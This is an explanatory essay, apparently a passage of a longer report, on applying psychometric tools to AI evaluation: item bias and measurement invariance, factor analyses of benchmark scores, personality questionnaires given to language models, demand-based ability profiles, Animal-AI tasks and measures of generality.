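Suppose a chatbot and a program that searches for rules both score 70 on the imagined reasoning test. They have had similar preparation, both can read the questions, and nobody objects to either harness. They could still differ in ability, because some puzzles might be harder for one kind of system than for the other.

Psychologists have this problem whenever they give a test to a new group of people, for instance after translating it. They want the test to have measurement invariance, which Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, define in simplified form as:

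F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here w is the ability or other trait, v is the group, and F is the probability of a score of x or lower. Once a tester knows someone's ability, learning their group doesn't change the prediction of their score, though groups can still have different average scores if they differ in ability.

### How biased items change the total

Item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that models answers to single questions, gives each test taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b. In its simplest model:

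chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A test taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 0.50 chance of answering it correctly. If the item is one unit harder, the chance is 0.27.

Suppose two systems, A and B, both have ability 0 and take a 100-item test. Sixty items have difficulty 0 for both systems. The other 40 have difficulty 0 for A and 1 for B, perhaps because that kind of question is new to B.

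| | Expected correct, 60 shared items | Expected correct, other 40 items | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 × 0.50 = 30 | 40 × 0.50 = 20 | 50 |
| System B | 60 × 0.50 = 30 | 40 × 0.27 = 11 | 41 |

B's expected total is about 9 points lower than A's, although the systems are equally able. Equal totals would also be misleading, because B would then be the more able system. B would need an ability of about 0.4 to have an expected total of 50, and at that level it would get 60% of the shared items right while A gets 50%.

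If all 100 items were one unit harder for B, its expected total would be 27. A system with ability −1 would have the same expected total on an unbiased test. The formula depends only on the difference between θ and b, so the tester could not tell from the answers alone whether the whole test is biased against B or B is weaker. The tester would need other evidence, such as scores on a version of the test without words.

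### Finding the biased items

When only some items are biased, a tester can find them by comparing test takers of equal ability. Psychometricians call this bias differential item functioning. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) describes a common check, a regression that uses each test taker's estimated ability and group to predict whether they get an item right. An item passes if knowing the group doesn't improve the prediction. If many systems like A and many like B took the test, belonging to B's group would lower the log-odds of success by 1 on each of the 40 biased items and make no difference on the other 60.

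But the estimate of ability usually comes from the same test. If the tester estimates it from all 100 items, systems like B will look less able than they are. The 60 fair items will then seem about 0.4 units too easy for them, and the 40 biased items will seem only about 0.6 units too hard. Testers therefore estimate ability from anchor items, which they have some reason to think are fair to both groups.

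Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used anchors to study translated benchmarks. They gave about 100 language models 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and a general knowledge test in seven. Their anchors were the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank changed least across languages. They used these anchors to put English and each other language on the same scale, then tested whether each remaining item had become unusually hard or easy in translation.

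The order of difficulty carried over only partly between languages. On a scale where 1 means that the items have the same order in every language and 0 means that any agreement is due to chance, the mathematics problems scored 0.54. Some problems kept almost the same rank in every language, while the ranks of others varied widely. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency comes from particular items and does not affect a whole language evenly. Items in science and medicine were more stable than items in business or the humanities, probably because their content depends less on language.

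Choosing anchors by their stability assumes that the stable items are the fair ones. That is reasonable for translations, where many items should be unaffected, but riskier when comparing different kinds of system. If 60 of the 100 items in the example were biased against B by the same amount and 40 were fair, a method that treated the majority as normal would flag the 40 fair items as too easy for B.

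This study compared the same models across versions of a test in different languages. Which items are hard may vary much more between different kinds of test taker. Most people do very well on visual puzzles such as ARC and little better than guessing on GPQA's science questions, while many language models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single ranking of the items by difficulty fits both groups.

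### Why the usual checks need more systems than there are

Educational testers have thousands of students in each group. Suppose a tester has 200 systems like A and 200 like B, all with ability 0. On a biased item, 50% of the first group and 27% of the second should succeed, a gap of 23 percentage points. Chance typically moves that gap by about 5 points, so the bias is easy to see. With ten systems of each kind, chance moves it by about 21 points, nearly as much as the bias.

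There may be hundreds of chatbots to test but only one chess engine with a script that reads puzzles. Many of the chatbots are also closely related. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing those that seemed too similar. Two hundred slightly different versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they may provide little more evidence than a handful of independent systems.

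*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to estimate the difficulty of exam questions by using language models in place of students. According to the review, the estimates become unreliable when the simulated students are too similar in ability, especially for easy questions that nearly all of them get right.

The AI systems available for testing are not a random sample from any population. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the models in use change far faster than human populations. A test item that was biased against the chatbots of 2024 may therefore be fair to those of 2026.

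A tester with only one system like B can still compare its success rates on different groups of items. B's rate on the 40 items should be 23 points below its rate on the other 60, whereas chance would typically produce a gap of only about 10 points. The tester has to single out those 40 items before seeing the results, because anyone who searches through enough groupings will find one on which a system did badly by luck.

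A real difference on an item may also be part of what the test is meant to measure. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) trained language models on 42,180 items from American school tests to predict which items would show differential functioning, then looked for the words that led to those predictions. Many of the words belonged to small sub-topics that the test makers had included on purpose. If the 40 items that are hard for B are all about geometry, they are biased only if the test is not meant to measure geometry.

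### One factor behind many benchmarks

A chatbot that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Researchers describe such patterns with factor analysis, which tries to explain the correlations between many tests by a few unobserved variables called factors. With a single factor f, the model for a test is:

score = loading × f + error

When the scores and the factor f are on a standard scale and the errors are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72, and the factor explains 81% of the variance in the first and 64% in the second. Researchers estimate the loadings from the observed correlations. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance.

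*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. One factor did not explain the results well, so the researchers used three, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and the prediction of ordinary text. These factors correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, so a change that improves one ability may harm another.

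Ilić and Gignac expected to find four separate abilities under a general one in their 591 AI models, as in a well-known theory of human intelligence, but that structure did not fit the data. In the statistical model they adopted, a general factor explained 66% of the variance in 12 tests, compared with 40 to 50% in typical human studies. The average correlation between the tests was 0.73, against about 0.45 to 0.50 for people. Part of the difference may come from the tests, since some had hundreds or thousands of items, which makes scores more reliable, and none measured spatial ability.

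Later studies mostly agree that the first factor is large. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor explained almost 70%, though the data supported up to three factors. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained about half of the variance in a broader and more recent collection. Epoch AI relies on this pattern when it combines 41 benchmarks into a single index of general capability.

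### Ability, size or shared aims

A common factor in language models' scores can appear without a general ability that some models have more of than others, though that is the obvious explanation. Suppose two benchmarks measure unrelated skills, and each standardised score is 0.8 times a model's size plus 0.6 times the particular skill. The scores will correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because larger models do better on both. If every model were the same size, the correlation would be zero.

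Model size accounts for part of the common factor. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. Kearns examined 4,395 models on 19 tasks and found that the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after removing what size predicted. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, adjusted for release date, since newer models tend to be better at everything. Removing the trend over time reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77% in a small sample of 19 models. Much of the common factor remained after both adjustments.

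It is also debatable whether correcting for model size removes a distortion or some of the ability itself. Among children of different ages, arithmetic and vocabulary scores correlate partly because older children do better on both. Correcting for age makes sense for finding which children are ahead for their age. But older children really are better at arithmetic, and larger models may really have more general ability, partly because of their size.

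Benchmark scores may also rise together because developers share training aims, which is a more serious rival to the explanation that systems have one general ability. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, in which a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In its "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but every large company does so because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

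Epoch AI found a small hint of the contingent world in the second component of its data, which was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on this component were good at agentic tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the title refers to "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and the benefit apparently did not extend fully to mathematics. Epoch AI does not consider this strong evidence, and models can be relatively better at certain tasks and still have a large general ability.

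An experiment would be more informative than further correlations. Researchers could train one copy of a model heavily in a single skill, such as programming, and compare it with a copy without that training on unrelated tasks. Broad improvement would support the deep explanation, and improvement in programming alone would support the contingent one. If the contingent explanation is right, a chatbot's score on one benchmark predicts its other scores only as long as its developers have worked on those skills too. A narrow system such as a chess engine has had no such work, so its chess score would not predict its scores on other tasks in the same way.

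### How the choice of systems changes the factor

A factor describes how scores vary within a sample, so adding systems to the sample can change the factor without changing any of the systems already in it. In an invented example, four chatbots and two narrow systems take a chess test and a translation test.

| | Chess | Translation | Correlation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot 1 | 20 | 20 | |
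| Chatbot 2 | 40 | 40 | |
| Chatbot 3 | 60 | 60 | |
| Chatbot 4 | 80 | 80 | 1.00 |
| Chess engine | 100 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Translation program | 0 | 100 | −0.43 |

Among the four chatbots, one factor explains all the differences in scores. Adding the chess engine removes the correlation between chess and translation scores, and adding the translation program as well makes it negative. A researcher with all six systems might conclude that being better at chess makes a system worse at translation, even though the chatbots' scores have not changed.

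None of the factor studies above tested this with systems as narrow as a chess engine. Krakauer came closest, applying principal component analysis to four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming in separate periods. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when companies began to specialise some models in long reasoning. This fits the idea that specialised systems weaken the factor, but the later group contained only four models, and the first component stayed above 90% when Krakauer pooled all the periods. Models from the same period are also more similar in overall ability, which lowers correlations even without specialisation.

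Human samples rarely raise this problem because almost nobody is excellent at one kind of test and very bad at all the others. Purpose-built programs often have this uneven profile, so the common factor in chatbots' test scores is as poor a guide to their abilities as the common factor in people's scores was to the abilities of Sanghi and Dowe's IQ-test program.

### Separating size from ability

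Kearns tried to improve on earlier factor studies with what the thesis calls the structured capabilities model, in which a language model's size influences several abilities, which in turn influence its benchmark scores. Both steps leave room for error, so two models of the same size can differ in ability, and a badly worded task can lower a score without lowering the estimate of ability much. Kearns also allowed for guessing and converted the scores so that each would follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

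In an ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks, all from the collection BIG-Bench Hard, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mainly a stand-in for size and that Ilić and Gignac's general factor probably was too.

The results do not quite support this. Kearns also fitted a version that used the S-shaped curves but left out size, and its three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. Changing the shape of the curve was therefore enough to break up the dominant factor. Including size did give a better balance between fit and simplicity on two standard measures, but that is a different finding. A technical choice about the curve can decide whether a general factor appears to dominate, which is slightly worrying.

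To test the model's predictions, Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated each system's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then estimated the link between those abilities and the missing task using the 80% of systems that scored lowest on that task, and used this link to predict the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 on the converted scale, compared with 1.47 for a rival method that summarises scores by their principal components and 3.56 for predictions from size alone.

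The structured model beat the rival on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the gap in average error came from one task, which involves working out when someone could have gone somewhere. It is clearer that scores on other tasks predict a missing score much better than a system's size does. But all 19 tasks were multiple-choice and came from the same collection, so Kearns only tested prediction between similar tasks. Predicting how a chatbot will do on a long programming job is much harder, and predicting anything about a chess engine from these data would be hopeless.

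### Personality questionnaires given to language models

Systems A and B in the first example differed only in how hard they found some of the items, but groups can differ more deeply. Psychologists usually check first whether the same items correlate with each other in both groups, then whether each item is as strongly related to the trait in one group as in the other, and then whether test takers with the same level of the trait give the same answers on average. Comparing group averages requires passing all three checks. Sühr and colleagues found that a human personality test failed the first when they gave it to language models.

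The researchers first used a 50-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion, with answers from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Some items are reversed, so agreeing with "I am introverted" counts against extraversion. The researchers flipped the scores on these items (so 5 became 1), then measured agreement bias as the average score on ordinary items minus the average on reversed ones. A consistent person scores about 0, and someone who fully agrees with everything scores 5 − 1 = 4.

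In a sample of about a million people, the average bias was close to 0. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 often agreed with both an item and its opposite, and their bias was 1.5. GPT-4's bias was 0.6, which was higher than 89% of people's but not statistically significant.

Equal scores can mean different things. On a questionnaire with equally many ordinary and reversed items, a respondent who fully agrees with everything out of habit gets an extraversion score of (5 + 1)/2 = 3. A moderately outgoing person who answers 3 throughout gets the same score, but only this person's score describes a level of extraversion.

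In their second experiment, Sühr and colleagues used a newer questionnaire in which each item is designed to measure one of the five traits. They asked each model to complete it 100 times, and in some versions of the experiment the models adopted personas, such as someone who loves to hike. When people answer the questionnaire, the items fall into five clear groups, one for each trait. The researchers didn't find this structure in the answers of any of the three models under any of the conditions they analysed. They conclude that either the models lack personality as psychologists define it for people, or the questionnaire measures something else in them.

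The study's weak point is what it counts as a test taker. A hundred questionnaires completed by one model may not vary the way a hundred people's answers do, and brief personas might not change all five traits. Sühr and colleagues raise this question but leave it open. The models are also from 2023, and newer ones might answer more consistently. But researchers who give a model personas and then report its "extraversion" rely on the same procedure, so they should check that the items still correlate with each other before interpreting the total score.

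Ability tests have correct answers, so a habit of agreeing cannot distort them in quite the same way. Testers still need to check whether the items form the same groups in people and chatbots. If the items of a reasoning test form one group among people but split by whether their wording is familiar among chatbots, the total score measures different things in each.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

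Evidence from outside the test can show whether a score means the same thing in different kinds of system. Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same ability, and discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between measures of different abilities. In Kearns's example, two mathematics benchmarks should rank models in a similar order, and each should agree less with a test of geography or history. If mathematics scores correlate equally well with everything, they are not evidence of a distinct mathematical ability.

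Current benchmarks meet the first requirement much better than the second. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other tasks, and compared how they rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Many of these correlations were calculated from only a few models, and comparing old models with new ones makes almost any two benchmarks agree. The small difference is therefore weak evidence that the categories correspond to separate abilities.

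A stronger study would measure at least two abilities in at least two formats, such as reasoning and memory for facts, each tested with written questions and with pictures. If the two reasoning tests correlate at 0.7 and the two written tests at 0.3, the scores depend mostly on the ability, whereas the reverse pattern would mean they depend mostly on the format.

The tester would have to find this pattern within each kind of system, because pooling the kinds can create agreement that exists in none of them. If chatbots score about 80 on two tests and search programs score about 20 on both, the pooled scores will correlate strongly even if the tests are unrelated within each group. Pooling can also hide agreement, as the chess engine's scores did in the table.

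A given score should also predict the same rate of success outside the test for both kinds of system. Suppose chatbots that score 70 on the reasoning test solve 60% of a set of new planning problems. If search programs that score 70 also solve about 60%, and the two kinds match at other scores too, equal scores support the same prediction for both. If the programs solve only 5%, equal scores don't support the same prediction, even if the scores accurately predict which programs will do better than others. The planning problems must be ones that neither kind of system was built for but both can attempt.

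Correlations between test scores can only be calculated across several systems, so a tester with a single purpose-built program can only check whether its scores fit the relation found in other systems. Ilić and Gignac describe a proposal by the psychologist Douglas Detterman for testing such a program. After IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, Detterman thought it would do badly on reasoning tests because IBM had designed it for the quiz. He proposed that experts write a new set of IQ tests. At the first level, programmers could supply data and algorithms once the tests were written, much as they had prepared Watson for the quiz. At the second level, the computer would have to organise the information itself with the algorithms it already had. Ilić and Gignac think today's language models may partly meet the second condition, but leave open whether the general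 factor in the models' scores reflects intelligence or achievement.

Some researchers doubt that strict invariance is necessary. The political scientist Christian Welzel and colleagues, who compare survey answers across countries, argue that the statistical checks for it reject useful measures, and that researchers should instead test whether scores relate to other national differences as theory predicts. Critics reply that this test already assumes the scores are comparable. For AI systems, a tester can reduce the problem by choosing outcomes that need little interpretation, such as whether a program runs correctly or a delivery arrives on time. A system's score can then be a useful predictor even if some items are biased, as long as the errors are small compared with the differences the tester cares about.

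When the bias is too large to ignore, the tester can compare systems on the unbiased items alone. In the first example, A and B each get 30 of the 60 shared items right on average, so the false difference disappears. This narrows the test, particularly if the 40 discarded items covered a part of the ability that the others do not. A tester who keeps all 100 items should report the two groups of items separately, or describe each item by what a system needs to answer it correctly, which does not depend on which other systems took the test.

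## Measuring narrow and general systems by the demands of each task

A chatbot that scores 70 on the imagined reasoning test may have failed the 30 hardest puzzles, or 30 puzzles of varying difficulty because they all involved geometry. To find out which, a tester can rate how much of each ability every puzzle demands, then find the level of demand at which the chatbot's success rate drops. This gives a profile with one number for each ability, which a tester could in principle draw up for a narrow system as well as a general one.

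### Evaluating a task or an ability

In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) distinguishes task-oriented from ability-oriented evaluation. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does a particular job, such as playing chess. Ability-oriented evaluation looks for signs of what a system can do, or learn to do, on problems new to it. Hernández-Orallo thinks specialised systems need task-oriented evaluation and general systems need ability-oriented evaluation.

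A specialised system has a definite job, so the tester can say what counts as doing it well without a theory of intelligence. The tester still has to choose how to combine the results, such as by taking the average or the worst case. A driving system that handles 999 out of 1,000 junctions safely does very well on the first measure and terribly on the second. Specialised systems also contain much knowledge that their makers built in for the task, so Hernández-Orallo thinks a test of such a system largely evaluates its makers. He credits Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov to the research team.

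Meertens and colleagues object that this division doesn't fit many real systems. A delivery robot has only one job, but it shares the pavement with people and other machines that behave unpredictably. Its job takes more general abilities, such as finding a way round an obstacle or noticing a fault in its own wheels. Meertens and colleagues accept that some specialised systems work in such controlled conditions that a task test is enough, but they don't think testers should assume this.

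The objection seems right, and it suggests that the choice depends more on what the tester wants to predict than on the kind of system. A sample of ordinary deliveries will show how the robot is likely to do on the same streets next month. The tester needs some idea of the abilities behind the robot's success to predict how it will cope in another city or in snow.

Even when a system's abilities are known, it still needs to be tested on the task. Meertens and colleagues describe an experiment with a swarm of robots doing warehouse work. The experimenters varied whether the robots knew a box's exact location or only which quarter of the area it was in, and whether they could diagnose their own faults or only detect them. The swarm with the most information of both kinds was not the most efficient.

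### From ratings to a profile

Suppose a tester rates every puzzle in the reasoning test from 0 to 5 for the logical reasoning it demands, and again for the scientific knowledge it demands. A chatbot's success rates might look like this:

| Demand level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 98% | 93% | 78% | 50% | 22% |
| Scientific knowledge | 92% | 76% | 50% | 24% | 8% |

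If the tester defines an ability as the level at which the chatbot succeeds half the time, the chatbot's profile is 4 for reasoning and 3 for knowledge. It will probably fail a new puzzle that demands level 2 reasoning and level 5 knowledge, likely because it lacks the knowledge.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, developed this procedure for 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how long it takes, which can make an item harder without requiring more reasoning or knowledge. For example, if a question counts as correct only when all ten of its easy sums are right, a system that gets each sum right 95% of the time will pass only about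 60% of the time. The researchers also recorded how easily a test taker could guess each answer.

The levels are based on what share of people can solve an item. As a rule of thumb, nearly everyone can solve a level 1 item, about one person in ten can solve a level 2 item, and so on up to one in 10,000 at level 5. Every scale uses the same rule, which is meant to make a level 4 for logic comparable to a level 4 for chemistry.

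Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. To find a model's success rate at level 3 of natural science, for example, they used only items that demand level 3 in natural science and no more than level 3 on any other scale. Otherwise, the model might have failed because of a higher demand on another scale. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rates across levels.

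Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science on this scale. It solved 62% of the items used for that estimate. If the tester repeated the level 5 items 500 times, the model's average score would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same. The estimate also doesn't depend on results from other systems, so adding a chess engine to the sample can't change it the way it changes a common factor.

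The researchers profiled 15 language models. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length did better at logic and mathematics, and also at picking out relevant information and working out what people believe, although the last result is based on only about 300 items.

*Nature* published the work on 1 April 2026. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* reports the study's conclusion that AI can reason up to a point, and that claims about AI reasoning conflict because they come from tests that demand different levels of the same abilities. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another. The different demands may well explain some of the disagreement, but they don't show whether a model solved the easier items by reasoning or by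 recalling similar ones.

### How well the ratings predict success

If the ratings capture what makes items hard, they should predict which new items a model will solve. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program on each model's results, using only each item's 18 ratings and guessing score. They compared it with a program that used the words in the question and with a language model fine-tuned to predict success.

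The measure of accuracy was AUROC, the chance that a method gives a higher probability of success to an item the model solved than to one it failed. A coin toss scores 0.5. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the better ones:

| | Demand ratings | Words in the question | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
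| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings are no better than the fine-tuned model at separating solved items from failed ones. But the program that uses them trains in four seconds instead of 300 hours, and its probabilities differ from the actual success rates by about 1 percentage point on average instead of 4. The ratings are also better at separating solved items from failed ones on new benchmarks, where prediction is most useful. Microsoft describes the method as about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, but the figures in the 2025 paper are AUROC values of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of results were predicted correctly.

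Predictions for new benchmarks were also worse for most of the reasoning models. The AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o but 0.71 for o1, the best model in the study. Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of very hard items, since o1 still solved many items at level 5. Current models are much stronger, so the shortage presumably matters more for them. The researchers added an imaginary point at level 20 when fitting each curve, assumed that every model fails there, and gave the point half the total weight. An estimated ability above 5 therefore depends heavily on that assumption. The researchers propose extending the scales with a second set of ratings for items that reach level 5 or more.

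*Scales++* (2025) has since used 16 of the scales, again with GPT-4o as the rater, to choose small sets of items that are cheaper to run. But all the systems in Zhou and colleagues' study were language models, so its results are not evidence that the method works for other kinds of system.

### Tasks adapted from animal research

Animal-AI, the simulated world with tasks taken from animal psychology, suits a wider range of test takers because none of its tasks requires language. The player moves a ball-shaped agent around a square arena and tries to collect food, shown as green and yellow spheres, before time runs out. Touching a red sphere ends the attempt with a penalty. Animal-AI has 300 tests, each in three versions, arranged in ten levels. The first level only requires reaching food. The eighth tests whether the agent remembers that an object still exists after the object goes behind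 a wall, and the tenth involves using objects as tools.

More than 60 entrants competed on these tasks in 2019. They trained their agents in the same simulated world on tasks they made up themselves, without seeing the test. *The Animal-AI Environment* explains that agents are usually tested on tasks from the same distribution as their training tasks, even when the exact tasks are new to them. Animal-AI entrants, however, knew the physics and the general theme but not which problems to expect.

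*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* compared the best entries with 59 children aged six to ten on 40 of the tasks, four from each level. The children did significantly better. A later paper, also called *The Animal-AI Environment*, notes that one of the two best entries, Trrrrr, had trained for 70 million steps. Neither the children nor the agents had practised much on these particular tasks, but the children had spent years handling real objects. This is good evidence that the children were better at the tasks, but weaker evidence that they would learn faster from the same starting point.

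In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the same 40 tasks, without extra training, to three language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models saw an image of the arena and replied with commands such as "Go(5)" or "Turn(90)", and could also write down their reasoning. The children outperformed the models too.

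Some of that gap may come from the commands. A model received no new images while its commands ran, and momentum carried the agent slightly further than the model had specified. Mecattaf and colleagues considered asking for a command on every frame, but that would have cost too much. They also decided against letting the models call ready-made functions, because these might have replaced the reasoning they wanted to test. The compromise was reasonable, but a model that understood the arena perfectly could still have steered badly. The models also date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

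### Inferring abilities from patterns of success

An agent that fails to find a hidden reward may lack object permanence, the understanding that objects still exist when they are out of sight. It may also have forgotten where the reward went, or be unable to get there. Other tasks can narrow down the cause. Suppose the agent reaches visible rewards 90% of the time and passes memory tasks 90% of the time, but finds hidden rewards only 8% of the time. If finding hidden rewards requires navigation, memory and object permanence, and each succeeds or fails independently, then the chance *p* that the agent succeeds at the object permanence part is given by 0.9 × 0.9 × *p* = 0.08. This makes *p* about 0.10, so object permanence is the likely weakness.

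Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, turned this kind of reasoning into a statistical method. The researcher first writes down a measurement layout, which specifies how the features of a task and the abilities of an agent combine to produce success. A program then works backwards from one agent's results to the ability levels that best explain them, with a margin of uncertainty for each. Their layout for 69 simple Animal-AI tasks was roughly:

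chance of success = f(navigation ability − distance) × f(visual ability − smallness of reward)

Here f is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The formula multiplies the two parts because good eyesight can't make up for an inability to move, or vice versa. The full version also allows for random errors and for agents that prefer turning left or right.

Burden and colleagues applied this layout to 68 competition entries. An agent called Juohmaru solved 54% of the tasks and did worse as rewards got smaller and further away, much as the layout assumes. Another, called sparklemotion, solved 36% but showed no such pattern, so its profile explains less about it. For agents that solved between 20% and 70% of the tasks, the method predicted results on held-out tasks better than the agent's average did.

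Nobody knows the true abilities of those entries, so the researchers also ran a blind test. One team invented 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results on tests of object permanence. A second team, which didn't know how the agents worked, used a layout to infer their profiles. It described about 75% of them correctly and did especially well with agents that had object permanence but failed for some other reason, such as poor navigation.

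The method missed the agents that the first team called fraudsters. One of their tricks was to go to where the reward was last visible, which often works even if the agent doesn't understand that the reward still exists. Of the agents in the study, these are the most like the purpose-built program that scored 90. A layout explains success by the abilities its author has listed, so success through a shortcut will count as evidence of one of those abilities unless some tasks make the shortcut fail. One way to expose this trick would be a task in which the reward visibly rolls behind a wall and must come to rest further along.

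### Separating level from generality

Profiles contain too many numbers to compare at a glance. In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed describing a system by two separate measures, its level of ability and its generality. On their account, a general system succeeds at nearly all tasks up to some level of difficulty and fails at harder ones, whereas a specialised system succeeds at scattered tasks across the range of difficulty.

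Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, give this version of the measure:

spread² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

generality = 1 / spread

In these formulas, h is difficulty, ψ(h) is the share of tasks of that difficulty that the system solves, and h̄ is the average difficulty of its successes. The area under the curve ψ can serve as the system's level of ability, as in Zhou and colleagues' scales.

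Suppose a test has 100 tasks spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10. A steady system solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it. An erratic system solves half the tasks at every difficulty. Both solve 50 tasks. The steady system has a spread of 3.2 and the erratic one a spread of 6.5, so the steady system is about twice as general.

| | Tasks solved | Spread | Generality | Variation in limit |
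|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady up to 5 | 50 | 3.2 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Erratic | 50 | 6.5 | 0.15 | 5 |
| Steady up to 8 | 80 | 6.5 | 0.15 | 0 |

In the third row, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 8 has about the same generality as the erratic one, only because its successes cover a wider range. This version of the formula therefore penalises a higher level, although it was meant to measure generality separately from level.

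The last column avoids the problem by treating each system as if it had a limit, below which it solves everything and above which it solves nothing. A steady system's limit never changes. The erratic system's results match those of a system whose limit is 0 half the time and 10 the other half, so its limit has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. For any curve ψ(h) that never rises with difficulty h, the standard deviation is √(2∫hψ(h)dh − (∫ψ(h)dh)²).

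This version also distinguishes the chess engine from a beginner with the same score. If the ten chess puzzles are spread evenly over all difficulties, the engine's average limit is 1 and the standard deviation is 3. A beginner that solves only the ten easiest puzzles also has an average of 1, but a standard deviation of 0. Comparing standard deviations only makes sense between systems at a similar level, since a system that solves nothing also has a standard deviation of 0.

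Neither version can distinguish a specialist from an unreliable system. A program that solves every puzzle about shapes and no others can have the same curve as one that succeeds at random. Running the test twice would tell them apart, because the specialist would solve the same puzzles again.

### Generality without a hidden ability

Dhar and colleagues think that evaluation needs generality but not a hidden property that explains it. They argue that people who test for "intelligence" tend to combine three assumptions: that a good system does well on many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property behind the results. They keep only the first, and mainly define a model's generality as its average performance over all the tasks it might face, weighted by how likely each task is.

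One argument against intelligence tests is that they predict other results poorly. Models that score higher on the ARC puzzles don't reliably rank higher on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answers they prefer, or on ordinary tasks such as extracting names from a text. Another is a thought experiment about three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot on all three sports and succeeds. The second assumes that handball and badminton are the sports that matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and finds nothing that fits all three.

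The thought experiment is not very convincing. The successful robot had practised polo and the second hadn't, so the difference may only reflect preparation. The third engineer fails because Dhar and colleagues stipulate that the sports have nothing useful in common, which is the point in dispute. A fairer contest would use a fourth sport that none of the engineers had considered.

Dhar and colleagues' definition suits a buyer who can test a random sample of the tasks a system will face, but the average is a poor guide if those tasks change. They say an average is not enough, because two systems with the same average can fail on quite different tasks, so they also consider difficulty and the spread. To rate difficulty, however, a tester already needs some idea of what makes tasks hard for the system.

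Zhou and colleagues' results are evidence that this idea can be useful. The demand ratings predict fairly well which items in a new benchmark a model will solve, which its average score can't do. This supports the view that there are some lasting regularities in what each model can do. It doesn't support a single hidden intelligence, since the profiles have 18 separate numbers, and Dhar and colleagues' argument is much stronger against one general property than against specific ones such as memory.

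### Whether human ratings suit machines

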